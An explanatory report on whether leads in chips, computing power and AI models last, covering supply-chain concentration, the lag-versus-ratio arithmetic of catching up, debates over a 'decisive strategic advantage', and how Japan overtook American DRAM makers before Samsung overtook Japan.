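# How Long Do Leads in Chips and Computing Power Last? The Record of Catch-Up Attempts and What It Says About AI

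## What does it mean to say that a lead in chips or AI will last?

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon that holds up to billions of transistors, the switches a computer uses to calculate and store data. Companies now use the most advanced chips in data centres to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The few firms that can make these chips depend on suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Some forecasts and government strategies assume that whoever is ahead today in AI chips, computing power or AI models will stay ahead, perhaps for good.

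The chip industry's history gives some reason to doubt that a lead will last. Japanese firms overtook American ones in memory chips in the 1980s, and Korean firms later overtook the Japanese. Taiwan's TSMC passed Intel, the American company that had led for decades, in making the most advanced processors. Other leads have survived every challenge so far, and several expensive attempts to catch up failed outright.

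In this report, the *leader* is the firm or country at the front of a technology, and the *follower* is the one trying to catch up. A *leadership change* happens when the follower passes the leader, either in world market share or in the most advanced product made in volume. The two don't always happen together, since a follower can sell more chips than anyone else while still making the previous generation.

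### From design to trained model

No firm makes an AI chip from start to finish, and no country could do so alone. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that production takes four to six months and involves more than 500 stages. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, follows an AI accelerator, a processor that does AI's heavy arithmetic, from first specification to the data centre.

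Making an AI chip starts with design. Nvidia, an American company that owns no chip factories, dominates this stage. Its engineers lay out circuits with specialised software from three main suppliers (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA). Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design accelerators for their own data centres.

A factory then needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The factory also needs machines that deposit and etch material and that clean and inspect the wafer. These come mostly from American and Japanese firms. Marciniak points out that the machines complement one another, so a factory with the best lithography machines in the world still cannot run without a good etching machine.

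TSMC, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, does about 90% of the world's advanced wafer fabrication, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Each generation of manufacturing, or process node, has a name in nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors, though it no longer measures a physical length. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a cutting-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and also requires know-how that outsiders struggle to replicate. Much of that know-how goes into raising the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

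For AI work, the processor needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips, the standard kind of working memory, and only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply it in quantity. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that fabrication takes place roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging roughly eight weeks before.

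Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into servers. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the servers in data centres with power, cooling and networking. A developer can train a model only after these steps. Training means using large amounts of data to adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well.

### A lead at one stage

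A firm or country can lead at any of these stages, and the leads differ greatly. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares them on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is in a few firms. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

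| Stage | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three largest) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three largest) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The figure for models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests on to many models, so it leaves out people who use a company's own chatbot. A full count would probably raise the index, though hardly to the level of packaging. The index also measures only one moment, so a one-year-old monopoly and a thirty-year-old one can have the same score.

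A lead at one stage has often failed to bring a lead at the next. ASML's monopoly has not made the Netherlands a producer of advanced processors. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, yet TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip inside them, according to AI News's account of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. It also matters whether the lead belongs to a firm or a country. The index stays near 500 when Akimitsu counts the organisations that produce frontier models, but it exceeds 5,000 when the count is by country, because nearly all of those organisations are American or Chinese. An American company can therefore lose its lead in AI models to another American company without changing the United States' position.

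The stage that matters most can shift within a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a packaging shortage in late 2024 and early 2025 that eased as TSMC added capacity and was followed by a shortage of HBM. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. A rival with excellent processor factories but no HBM would have gained little that year.

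The power to refuse to sell does carry over. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking machines or know-how abroad, nearly closed that market. China has similar power over gallium, a metal. It produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Akimitsu explains why the threat lies in the refusal rather than the price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by about θ per cent. For gallium in a chip, θ is close to zero, so even a steep price rise hardly matters, but a chipmaker that cannot get the metal cannot make the chip.

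### Durable and irreversible leads

People who say that a lead "will last" may mean either of two things, and the evidence for one does little for the other.

A *durable* lead lasts for a stated number of years despite serious, well-funded attempts to end it. If nobody has tried to overtake the leader, its long stay at the front is weak evidence about what would happen if somebody did. Without a stated number of years, the claim that a lead is durable can never turn out false. For example, the claim that TSMC will still make the world's most advanced processors in 2036, whatever its rivals spend, is false if Samsung, Intel or a Chinese foundry gets a more advanced process into volume production before then.

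An *irreversible* lead reinforces itself, so that no later effort by the follower can close it. This is a much stronger claim, and a long lead is not enough to establish it. A company may lead for thirty years because it outspends its rivals every year, then lose its place soon after it stops. Evidence of irreversibility has to show how being ahead makes the leader pull further ahead, and that this effect is strong enough to overcome whatever the follower does in response. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, makes much the same distinction between temporary first-mover gains and advantages that reinforce themselves.

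The strongest evidence that a lead is not irreversible would be a follower narrowing the gap after the loop had supposedly taken hold. Signs that the loop was weakening would also count, for instance if each extra billion dollars the leader spent on chips brought a smaller improvement than the last. A lead that ended after twenty-five years would be durable by most standards, but not irreversible.

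### Measuring the gap

One can measure a follower's distance in time or in quantity. The *lag* is how many years ago the leader was where the follower is now. The *ratio* is the leader's performance or output divided by the follower's. If the frontier grows by a fraction g each year, a simple formula connects them:

**ratio = (1 + g)^lag**

To see why, suppose the leader's output today is F. If the follower lags by L years, its output today equals the leader's output L years ago, which is F divided by (1 + g)^L. The leader's output is therefore (1 + g)^L times the follower's.

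The same lag in years means a larger ratio when the frontier grows faster. If the frontier doubles every year (g = 1), a three-year lag is a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If it grows 30% a year (g = 0.3), the same lag is a factor of 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2. Conversely, an eightfold ratio equals a lag of three years in the fast-growing field and almost eight years in the slow one. Readers therefore also need the growth rate to interpret a headline that puts a country "three years behind" or "eight times smaller."

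Annual doubling is a plausible rate for AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to between 65,000 and 75,000 a year later, slightly less than double. The four American designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.4.

Fast growth also produces a result that confuses many arguments about who is catching up. Suppose the frontier doubles yearly and a follower keeps exactly three years behind:

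| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 56 |

After three years the follower has reached the leader's old level. It is still three years behind, and the leader's level is still eight times its own, but the absolute gap is eight times what it was. An optimist can cite the follower's eightfold growth and a pessimist can cite the wider gap, using the same figures.

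Even keeping the lag constant is hard when the leader's output doubles every year, because the follower's output must double every year too. To close a three-year lag within six years, the follower must make nine years of the leader's progress in six. If the leader's output doubles every year, the follower must multiply its own by about 2.8 every year. If the leader's output grows 30% a year, the follower's must grow about 48% a year.

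The formula assumes steady growth. If the frontier speeds up from growing 30% a year to doubling every year and stays at that rate, the ratio for a follower that remains three years behind rises from 2.2 to 8. A follower that kept the ratio at 2.2 would end up only about 14 months behind.

Lag is the natural measure of when a follower will reach a given capability. If the leader's model can do something dangerous today, a follower with an 18-month lag will have a model that can do it about 18 months from now. Ratio is a better measure for a direct contest, in which each side runs as many copies of its AI as its chips allow.

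### The claim and its critics

The strongest version of the claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises the reasoning. In past technology races, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a gap is decisive depends on how fast AI improves as it nears and passes human ability, a period Bostrom calls the takeoff. If the takeoff is slow, the second project reaches this stage before the first has got far, but if it is fast, the first may finish while the second is still near the start, even if the second set off only a little later.

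In the formula, Bostrom's argument corresponds to a higher g with the same lag. With a six-month lag, the leader has about 1.4 times the follower's capability if capability doubles every year, and 64 times if it doubles every month. The lag can also change. In a talk, Bostrom (2017) guessed that the nearest follower would be a couple of years behind the leader if developers keep their work secret, and a few months behind if they share it.

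The idea has since entered arguments about national strategy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "will give a decisive military advantage". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, objects that these arguments combine several separate claims: that such a technology is possible, that the United States can build it soon enough, and that racing for it is wise once rivals react. He adds that a much stronger country cannot always impose its will, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. His examples are evidence against domination but not against a lasting lead, so a country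 could keep its lead in AI for decades and still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

Even a lead of a few months could be decisive if it came at the right moment and its holder acted at once. A strategy that counts on this works only if today's leader is still ahead at that moment, which may be years away.

Another version of the claim involves no sudden jump. A company with more computing power trains better models and serves more customers, then spends the income on more chips, and the cycle repeats. In RAND's model, this reinvestment loop can keep widening an economic lead even when rivals copy the technology fairly freely. There are already hints of it in the market. According to Epoch AI, HBM is so scarce that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. A follower without that income cannot make such an offer. This is evidence that rich buyers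 can secure supply ahead of others, but it is much less clear whether they gain enough from this to make their lead permanent.

Both versions conflict with an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a reply to Grace's summary. He argues that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, because a small group with a better tool still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, and because it normally earns most by selling the tool. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely, and saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without one. Budgets have grown since then, and the four chip designers paid $52 billion for components in 2025. An organisation that could spend that much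 would need a gain of about 200-fold to reach the same $10 trillion (10,000 times $1 billion). That is still a huge jump, but Christiano's argument is somewhat weaker than it was.

Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues for diffusion with more recent evidence. He says that the AI race has no finish line, that models are fast becoming cheap and interchangeable, and that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The nuclear case is a good reason not to call a lead permanent, but it offers less reassurance that a short lead wouldn't matter, since four years would be a very long time in a field that doubles every year. RAND's companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, accepts that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded, and considers what would have to be different about AI for the pattern to break.

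The history of chips is a relevant test for AI because AI's computing power comes from the chip industry, and because that industry's leaders were rich, knew that others were chasing them, and faced rivals backed by governments. But it may be a poor guide in two ways. AI may come to take over the research that produces its successors, which no past chip could do, and this could make leads last longer. Developers can also copy a model faster than any follower could copy a chip factory, which could make leads shorter.

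## How did Japan overtake the United States in memory chips?

Intel opened the market for DRAM in 1970 with a chip that stored 1K (about a thousand) bits of data. A new generation arrived every three or four years and stored four times as much as the last (4K, 16K, 64K and so on). Japanese electronics firms had almost caught up in 1K chips when American firms moved on to 4K, and in 4K chips when the Americans moved on to 16K, according to Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*.

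The engineers in these attempts largely did what they had set out to do, and by 1976 Japanese firms dominated their home market in all but the most advanced chips. The attempts still failed, because each aimed at the chip the leader was making when the attempt began. If a follower needs four years to master a generation and the leader brings out a new one every four years, the follower always finishes one generation late.

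### Two generations at once

The method changed during the VLSI Project (1976–80), a research programme that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran with Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. VLSI, or very large-scale integration, refers to chips with far more transistors than those of the mid-1970s. The ministry was more worried about computers than memory, because IBM was planning a new generation of machines that would use such chips and Japanese computer makers needed machines that could compete.

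Shin calls the new method a *dynamic catch-up strategy*. Japanese firms developed the 16K chip and its successor, the 64K, at the same time, and they put more of their research into manufacturing processes than into new products. They had a 64K DRAM in 1979, at nearly the same time as the Americans. They also made the 16K chip in volume, at lower cost and better quality, and Shin thinks this was the main reason they overtook the Americans. The strategy was expensive because a firm had to pay for two generations of research and equipment at once.

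American firms also had production problems. A recession delayed their production of the 16K chip, and the three leading firms then had trouble manufacturing it (Langlois and Steinmueller, *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, 1999). By mid-1979 Japanese firms had 42% of the market. For the 64K chip, the Japanese firms chose a conservative design that they could make by scaling up their existing process. Intel, Mostek and National Semiconductor tried new designs and new processes at the same time, and had trouble getting either to work in the factory.

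The delay was costly because a firm's unit costs fall as it produces more, an effect called learning by doing. A firm that starts early already has lower costs when its rival begins, so it can cut prices. According to American industry figures cited by the Cato Institute, a 64K chip sold for $25 to $30 in early 1981 and about $5 a year later. A firm that was a year late therefore had to sell its first chips for about a fifth of the earlier price.

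Langlois and Steinmueller give the highest market share that Japanese firms reached in each generation. The American share was the remainder, so it fell from 95% for the 1K chip to 2% for the 4M:

| DRAM generation | Japan's highest share |
|---|---|
| 1K | 5% |
| 4K | 17% |
| 16K | 41% |
| 64K | 71% |
| 256K | 92% |
| 1M | 96% |
| 4M | 98% |

These figures leave out the chips that IBM and the telephone company AT&T made for themselves, so they overstate the American collapse. They also date the change in leadership slightly later than Shin does, because they show American firms still outselling Japanese firms in 16K chips and losing first place only with the 64K. *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025) estimates that Japan's share of the whole DRAM market was roughly 25% in 1978 and 80% in 1987.

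Shin dates the change to 1980, so Japan caught up about ten years after Intel's first DRAM. But Japan's government had been running computer and chip programmes since 1962, and measured from then, the effort took almost twenty years.

Some of Japan's advantage was luck. In the early 1970s nearly half the chips sold in Japan went into desktop calculators. Calculators and other portable products need to save power, so Japanese firms gained experience with CMOS, a low-power type of circuit. American firms preferred NMOS, which was cheaper at first. By 1983–84 CMOS had become cheaper, and much of what the Americans had learned about NMOS was obsolete.

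Japanese firms also took a risk on larger wafers, while the leading American firms were cautious. In the late 1970s, chipmakers began to move from 3-inch wafers to 5-inch ones, which have about 2.8 times the area and so hold many more chips. The new equipment could easily have produced poor yields for some time. Shin gives this difference limited weight because all chipmakers replace their equipment every few years, so old factories hold a leader back less than they do in steel.

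### The Hewlett-Packard test

In 1977 the American company Hewlett-Packard began making a computer that used 16K memory chips. When its American suppliers could not deliver enough good ones, it reluctantly began buying from Japan as well. It then compared chips from three American and three Japanese makers, and Richard Anderson, one of its executives, presented the results in Washington in March 1980. According to Shin, chips from the best American firm had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese firm.

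Accounts agree that Japanese chips were of higher quality than American ones, but they differ on the size of the gap. House (2012), in *Thoughts about the Art Fong narrative memoir*, describes the Japanese chips as more than 1,000% better at first inspection and 500% better over time. The Los Angeles Times (1995) dates the study to 1979 and puts Japanese defect rates at one twenty-seventh of American ones. Langlois and Steinmueller's estimate for the early 1980s is more modest, with Japanese rates between a half and a tenth of American ones.

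American chipmakers had reasons to distrust the test. Hewlett-Packard was quarrelling with Texas Instruments over patents and competing with Intel in microprocessors, so the speech looked to some like a vendetta. Executives also said that Japanese companies were screening out their bad chips before shipping. But Anderson had reported that prices were about the same, so even if they were, customers got better chips for the same money.

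Screening also cannot explain why Japanese firms had higher yields. Langlois and Steinmueller cite an American government study that put the average yield in 1986 at 75% for Japanese firms and 60% for American ones. With the same number of chips on each wafer, a firm with a 75% yield has a quarter more chips to sell than one with a 60% yield.

American chipmakers later copied a set of Japanese practices, including preventive maintenance and automatic monitoring of the production process, and their defect rates fell sharply. House, who managed engineers at Hewlett-Packard, credits much of the Japanese advantage to a measuring instrument from the company's joint venture in Japan, an instrument American chipmakers had ignored in 1974. It may have helped, but one instrument is unlikely to account for so much.

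### Who could afford to keep investing

According to Shin, Japanese chipmakers invested 17.8% of their sales in plant and equipment between 1973 and 1978, while American chipmakers invested 12%. By 1983 the Japanese companies were also investing more in total.

Japan's large electronics firms belonged to *keiretsu*, groups of companies with close ties to one another and to a bank. The banks lent to the firms on favourable terms, and the central bank lent generously to the banks. The firms also sold televisions, computers and telephone equipment, and could use money from those businesses to keep building chip factories in a bad year for chips.

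Meanwhile, the government protected the home market. Its tariff on chips was 15% for many years, then fell to 12% in 1972 and to the American level of about 10% by 1980, when Japanese firms no longer needed protection. Negrine and colleagues add that MITI required any foreign firm licensing its technology in Japan to offer the licence to every Japanese firm that asked.

In the United States, by contrast, antitrust rules kept IBM and AT&T from selling chips on the open market, which left the field to specialised companies. Their profits were below the average for American manufacturing, and most had no parent company to support them. In a downturn they cut investment and laid off workers. When demand recovered, they were slow to commit to new factories and ran short of capacity. This probably caused the shortage that led Hewlett-Packard to turn to Japan.

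American firms had another explanation. They said the Japanese were dumping, or selling below cost to drive them out of business. Langlois and Steinmueller point out that a low early price can make sense without any such plan. A firm that sells more chips early learns faster how to make them for less, so a price below this year's cost may be above next year's. Texas Instruments had priced this way in the 1960s and 1970s. A firm can do this only if it can bear the early losses, and the Japanese firms were better able to.

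### How much did the VLSI Project matter?

The VLSI Project cost about $330 million, and the government paid about 40% of it. Its admirers point to the joint laboratory, where about 100 researchers from the five rival companies worked together. Yasuo Tarui, the laboratory's director, attributed its success partly to the choice of research topics, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. Researchers worked on basic problems that all the firms shared, such as printing finer patterns and improving silicon crystals, and not on product design. The project produced more than 1,000 patents.

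In *VLSI Revisited*, Sigurdson (2004) describes a consensus that the project was exceptionally successful. He estimates that the project's research money in its early years was worth 3% to 4% of Japanese firms' chip sales. That is a lot for one research programme, but only about a fifth of what the firms spent on plant and equipment.

The sceptics have the stronger case about the joint laboratory. Langlois and Steinmueller report that the companies strongly opposed it and accepted it as a condition of the subsidies. Only 15% to 20% of the budget went to joint research, and the rest to the companies' own laboratories. Negrine and colleagues add that the companies did not send their best people.

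Much of the research aimed to print circuits with electron beams instead of light, but chip factories kept using light. The work did have some use, because electron-beam machines later helped make masks, the stencils that carry a circuit's pattern. Matsushita, which was not part of the project, announced a chip that already met the project's original target of 256K, and the organisers hastily raised the target to 1M.

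Japanese companies must have owed most of their early gain to their own factories and to American mistakes rather than to the joint research. The 16K chip went on sale in 1976, the year the project began, and Japanese companies had 42% of the market by mid-1979, before the project had finished. The project could have done more for the 64K chip and its successors.

Shin takes a middle position. He accepts that the joint work was limited but thinks the project gave companies a common direction, towards the next generation of chips and better manufacturing. This is plausible but very hard to test, because the same companies also had a protected market and banks willing to wait for returns. MITI's later record suggests that government direction was not enough by itself. Its Fifth Generation Project, an attempt in the 1980s to overtake American computer firms through artificial intelligence, proved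 far too ambitious.

### The United States returns to first place

By 1986 Japan had passed the United States in sales of all chips, with 48% of the world market. A recession and collapsing prices had just driven most American firms out of DRAM. Of those that sold chips on the open market, only Micron and Texas Instruments kept making DRAM, and Texas Instruments made its DRAM in Japan. Intel, which had pioneered DRAM, gave it up and concentrated on microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. It had created the first microprocessor in 1971.

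The loss of DRAM did not ruin American chipmaking as a whole, though many people in the industry had expected it to. They believed that a firm improved its manufacturing by making memory, and that without it the firm would fall behind in everything else. Langlois and Steinmueller explain that firms had been learning from high-volume production, whatever the chip. Microprocessors supplied that volume once personal computers sold in large numbers.

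Intel ended agreements to share its microprocessor technology with other companies, and brought out new models faster. It also reportedly cut its defect rate to a tenth of its earlier level. Some industry officials say the 1986 US–Japan trade agreement, which set minimum prices for some Japanese chips, gave Intel the income to do this. By 1994 Intel was the world's largest chipmaker, with sales of $9.85 billion, about $1 billion more than NEC.

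Demand helped even more. Sales of microprocessors and related chips grew from about $7 billion in 1988 to $24 billion in 1994, and American firms made 66% of those sales. Memory sales also grew quickly, from about $12 billion to $32 billion. The Americans recovered because they dominated the faster-growing segment while Korean firms were taking memory sales from Japan. A stronger yen also made Japanese exports more expensive.

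The American government had meanwhile tried to copy the VLSI Project. In 1987 it agreed to help fund SEMATECH, a research consortium of 14 American firms. The government contributed $100 million a year, and the members together contributed the same amount. The firms planned to develop advanced manufacturing technology together, but they did not want to share their secrets and could not agree on what to research. SEMATECH turned instead to helping the American companies that made chipmaking equipment. Its spending on projects with them rose from $30 million in 1989 to $130 million in 1991.

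Negrine and colleagues call SEMATECH pivotal and give much of the credit to Robert Noyce, the Intel co-founder who led it. Langlois and Steinmueller are more doubtful, because the recovery had begun before the consortium produced many results, but they cite evidence that it reduced duplicated research and improved cooperation between chipmakers and their suppliers. SEMATECH was probably useful, but the growth of the personal computer explains far more of the recovery.

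American firms were back in first place by 1993, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*, and by 1997 they had more than half the world market, compared with Japan's 29%. The United States therefore lost its lead in total chip sales for only about seven years, and regained it through other kinds of chips without winning back DRAM.

A chipmaker that gives up a market needs another product to fall back on. When Intel left DRAM, it had been making microprocessors for more than a decade, but nobody had planned for the personal computer to become so important. Japan's government and firms had been trying to catch up with IBM in large computers. In *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry*, Hutcheson recalls Noyce comparing the business to driving in fog, where Japan had the easier job of following the taillights of the car ahead. Once Japanese firms were in front, they had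 to judge for themselves where demand was going, and they missed the personal computer.

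## How did Korea take memory from Japan, and why has it kept it?

South Korea entered the chip industry in the mid-1960s as a source of cheap labour. American companies sent parts and machines to Korean plants, where workers assembled chips solely for export. Korean firms began to make memory in earnest only in the early 1980s. By then the *chaebol*, large business groups controlled by their founding families, had built up money and managers in heavy industry and had learned mass production by making consumer electronics.

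Samsung sold its first DRAM, a 64K chip, in 1984. Japanese firms had one in 1979, so Samsung started roughly five years behind. According to Shin, Samsung became the world's largest DRAM producer in 1992 and the largest producer of all kinds of memory in 1993. Korea passed Japan in 1999, lost first place during a financial crisis at its second chipmaker, Hynix, and regained it in 2002.

Those dates refer to market share. Samsung caught up in technology slightly earlier, in 1991, when it became the first company to mass-produce the 16M chip. It had gone from the 64K chip to the 16M in seven years, compared with about twelve for the Japanese firms.

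### The advice against trying

Samsung went ahead against official advice. In a confidential report, the Korea Development Institute, a public research body, told the government that a country could have a semiconductor industry only if it had more than 100 million people, income per person above $10,000, and a home market that bought more than half of its chips. Only Japan qualified in East Asia, and Korea, with about 40 million people, met none of the conditions. A senior economic official said privately that chips would be the first business failure of Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-Chul.

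The institute had apparently assumed that Korea would need the same conditions as Japan. Japanese chipmakers had found their first customers in a large home market, but Korean chipmakers could find theirs abroad, and they still exported about 90% of their output in 1989. The institute also looked at the size of Korea rather than the size of Samsung, which had to pay for the factories. Samsung Group's sales in 1987 were $21.1 billion, slightly more than Toshiba's and not far below Hitachi's.

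The institute was right about the danger, though. Samsung's memory business lost money for its first seven years, and Shin thinks it could have closed if the rest of the group hadn't helped it. But Shin takes the institute's words from a 2002 account by a Samsung insider, who had some reason to make success look unlikely.

Accounts differ on how much the state helped. Shin describes the decision as Samsung's own and says that government programmes came later. Thorbecke, in *Strengthening semiconductor manufacturing*, gives the government a larger role, arguing that Samsung could afford the investment because the state guaranteed its loans, and that the state maintained credit only for firms that succeeded in exporting. The two accounts are compatible, because officials could doubt that Samsung would succeed in chips while running a financial system that let a big exporter borrow for years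 without making a profit.

### Larger wafers and stacked cells

Like the Japanese firms before it, Samsung developed two generations of memory chips at once, the 4M and the 16M. In the late 1980s it also had to make two technical choices that could have ruined it.

Samsung chose 8-inch wafers when most chipmakers used 6-inch ones and only IBM had moved its production to the larger size. Because of its larger area, an 8-inch wafer holds about 1.8 times as many chips of the same size. The equipment to process it cost 1.4 times as much at list prices, but Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much. The industry was in a recession, and equipment makers gave large discounts to a customer willing to try new machines.

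The saving follows from dividing the extra cost by the extra output. At the price Samsung paid, the capital needed for each chip was 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67 of what a rival needed, which is a third less. At list prices the figure would have been 1.4 ÷ 1.8, or 0.78. About a third of Samsung's saving therefore came from buying when nobody else wanted to. Samsung did the same again when it moved to 12-inch wafers a decade later:

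| Change of wafer | Investment at list price | Investment as Samsung paid it | Output | Capital per chip as paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-inch to 8-inch | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 0.67 |
| 8-inch to 12-inch | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 2.3 times | 0.57 |

The calculation assumes that the same share of chips works on both sizes of wafer, and Samsung was gambling that it would. If its yield on 8-inch wafers had fallen to two-thirds of its rivals' yield on 6-inch ones, for example 50% against 75%, the whole saving would have disappeared.

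The other choice was how to build the memory cell. A DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. As engineers fitted more cells on a chip, they ran out of room to lay the capacitors flat on the surface. They could either build the capacitor down into a trench in the silicon or stack it above the surface. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, chose trenches, while Samsung and Hitachi chose stacks. Samsung's engineers accepted that trenches gave consistent quality but thought trenches would make the chip harder to shrink later.

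Toshiba and NEC were late with the 4M chip because their yields fell and they had to switch to stacks partway through development. Hitachi briefly took first place before Samsung passed it. Samsung may have been somewhat lucky in its choice of cell design, since the best-informed companies in the industry had split evenly over it. But Hitachi made the same choice and still lost, so the design can't have been the whole reason.

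Samsung's heavy investment explains much of the rest. Between 1987 and 1992, its semiconductor division spent 39.8% of its revenue on plant and equipment, compared with an industry average of 20.5%. From 1988 to 1991, it invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAM, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the biggest spender in Japan.

Japanese firms could have matched this, since they too belonged to large groups with other sources of income, but they chose to invest elsewhere. By the late 1980s most of the industry thought DRAM was becoming a commodity with thin profits and volatile prices, and Japanese managers wanted to move into chips designed for particular uses, which promised steadier margins. Korean firms had heard the same forecast, but they had already spent heavily on memory factories and had no other chip business to move into. Shin thinks this made them more willing to take risks.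 Hutcheson lists arrogance from success first among six causes of Japan's decline, but leaving a low-margin business for a better one need not be arrogant, and Intel had just done so and prospered.

### The 1986 trade agreement

When Korean firms began shipping 64K chips in the mid-1980s, Japanese firms were further down the learning curve and could undercut them. Some observers accused the Japanese firms of pricing low to drive the newcomers out.

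American firms were making similar complaints. They filed cases over dumping and Japan's closed home market, and in 1986 the two governments signed the Semiconductor Trade Agreement. Under the agreement, Japanese firms would raise prices and limit exports, and American companies would get 20% of the Japanese market.

The agreement in effect set a minimum price for DRAM. The price of the 256K chip stopped falling and rose slightly over the next three years, whereas the 64K's price had collapsed. Korean companies had not signed the agreement, so they could sell as many chips as they could make at the higher price. Thorbecke writes that Samsung put the income into research and new factories.

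Washington had intended to help American chipmakers, most of which had already left DRAM. The agreement gave the Japanese firms an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion in extra profit, but it kept them from cutting prices, their most effective way to fight Samsung, when Samsung was weakest. It is hard to know whether Samsung would have survived without the agreement. Its seven years of losses must have included some of the years of high prices, so without those prices the losses would have been larger and perhaps lasted longer. But Taiwanese newcomers benefited from the same high prices and never came close to first place, so the agreement did little more than give time to firms that could use it.

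### Why the lead stopped moving

Before Samsung, first place in memory tended to pass to a new company with each generation of chip. After 1993 Samsung kept it for three decades. Shin gives four reasons, drawing heavily on interviews with Samsung officials and on the company's own data. His account is therefore reliable on what Samsung did, but less so on how far its rivals fell short.

Samsung kept investing when its competitors cut back. It raised its capital spending in 1998, just after the Asian financial crisis, while they were reducing theirs. Its spending peaked in 2003, when the rest of the industry's was at its lowest. It began testing 12-inch wafers in early 1997, two to four years ahead of its competitors, and started volume production on them in 2001.

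This became easier as Samsung grew. From 1993 to 2003 it invested 26% of its revenue, only slightly above the industry's 23.2%. Yet its dollar investment rose from 2.8 times the average of the four main Japanese DRAM makers in 1988–91 to 4.7 times in 1993–2000. Overtaking Japan had been a strain, but once ahead, Samsung could outspend every rival while investing a nearly ordinary share of its revenue. Of all the episodes in memory chips, this comes closest to a self-reinforcing lead, because higher sales paid for more factories, which lowered costs and raised sales further. But the cycle still depended on managers' willingness to invest during slumps, and the Japanese firms had once benefited from the same cycle and let it stop.

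The second reason was speed in the ramp-up, the period between a working sample and full production. Chip prices are highest then, so a few months matter a lot. Toshiba had a 16M sample in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and Toshiba's ran much faster, but Samsung was the first to make the chip in volume. Samsung built its design offices and factories on one site and had production engineers work on each chip from the start. When something went wrong, its teams investigated the most likely causes at the same time instead of one after another. It also used small pilot lines to estimate yields before committing a factory. On its first full run of 12-inch wafers, its yield was close to 80%, which the industry had thought impossible at that stage.

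Samsung then used methods developed for future chips to make its current ones smaller. Its first 16M DRAM measured 126.7 square millimetres, the 1993 version 93, and the late 1995 version 60, so a wafer could hold about twice as many chips as it had four years before. Japanese firms that were late with one version of a chip hoped to catch up with the next, but Samsung was already selling that version.

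Flash memory gave Samsung another advantage. Flash keeps its data when the power is off, so phones and other portable devices need it. The market grew from $1.8 billion in 1995 to $33.3 billion in 2013, when it was about half of all memory sales. Samsung could make flash on production lines that were too old for the latest DRAM, which let it spread the cost of a factory over more years. It took first place in flash in 2003, although Toshiba often developed new generations sooner.
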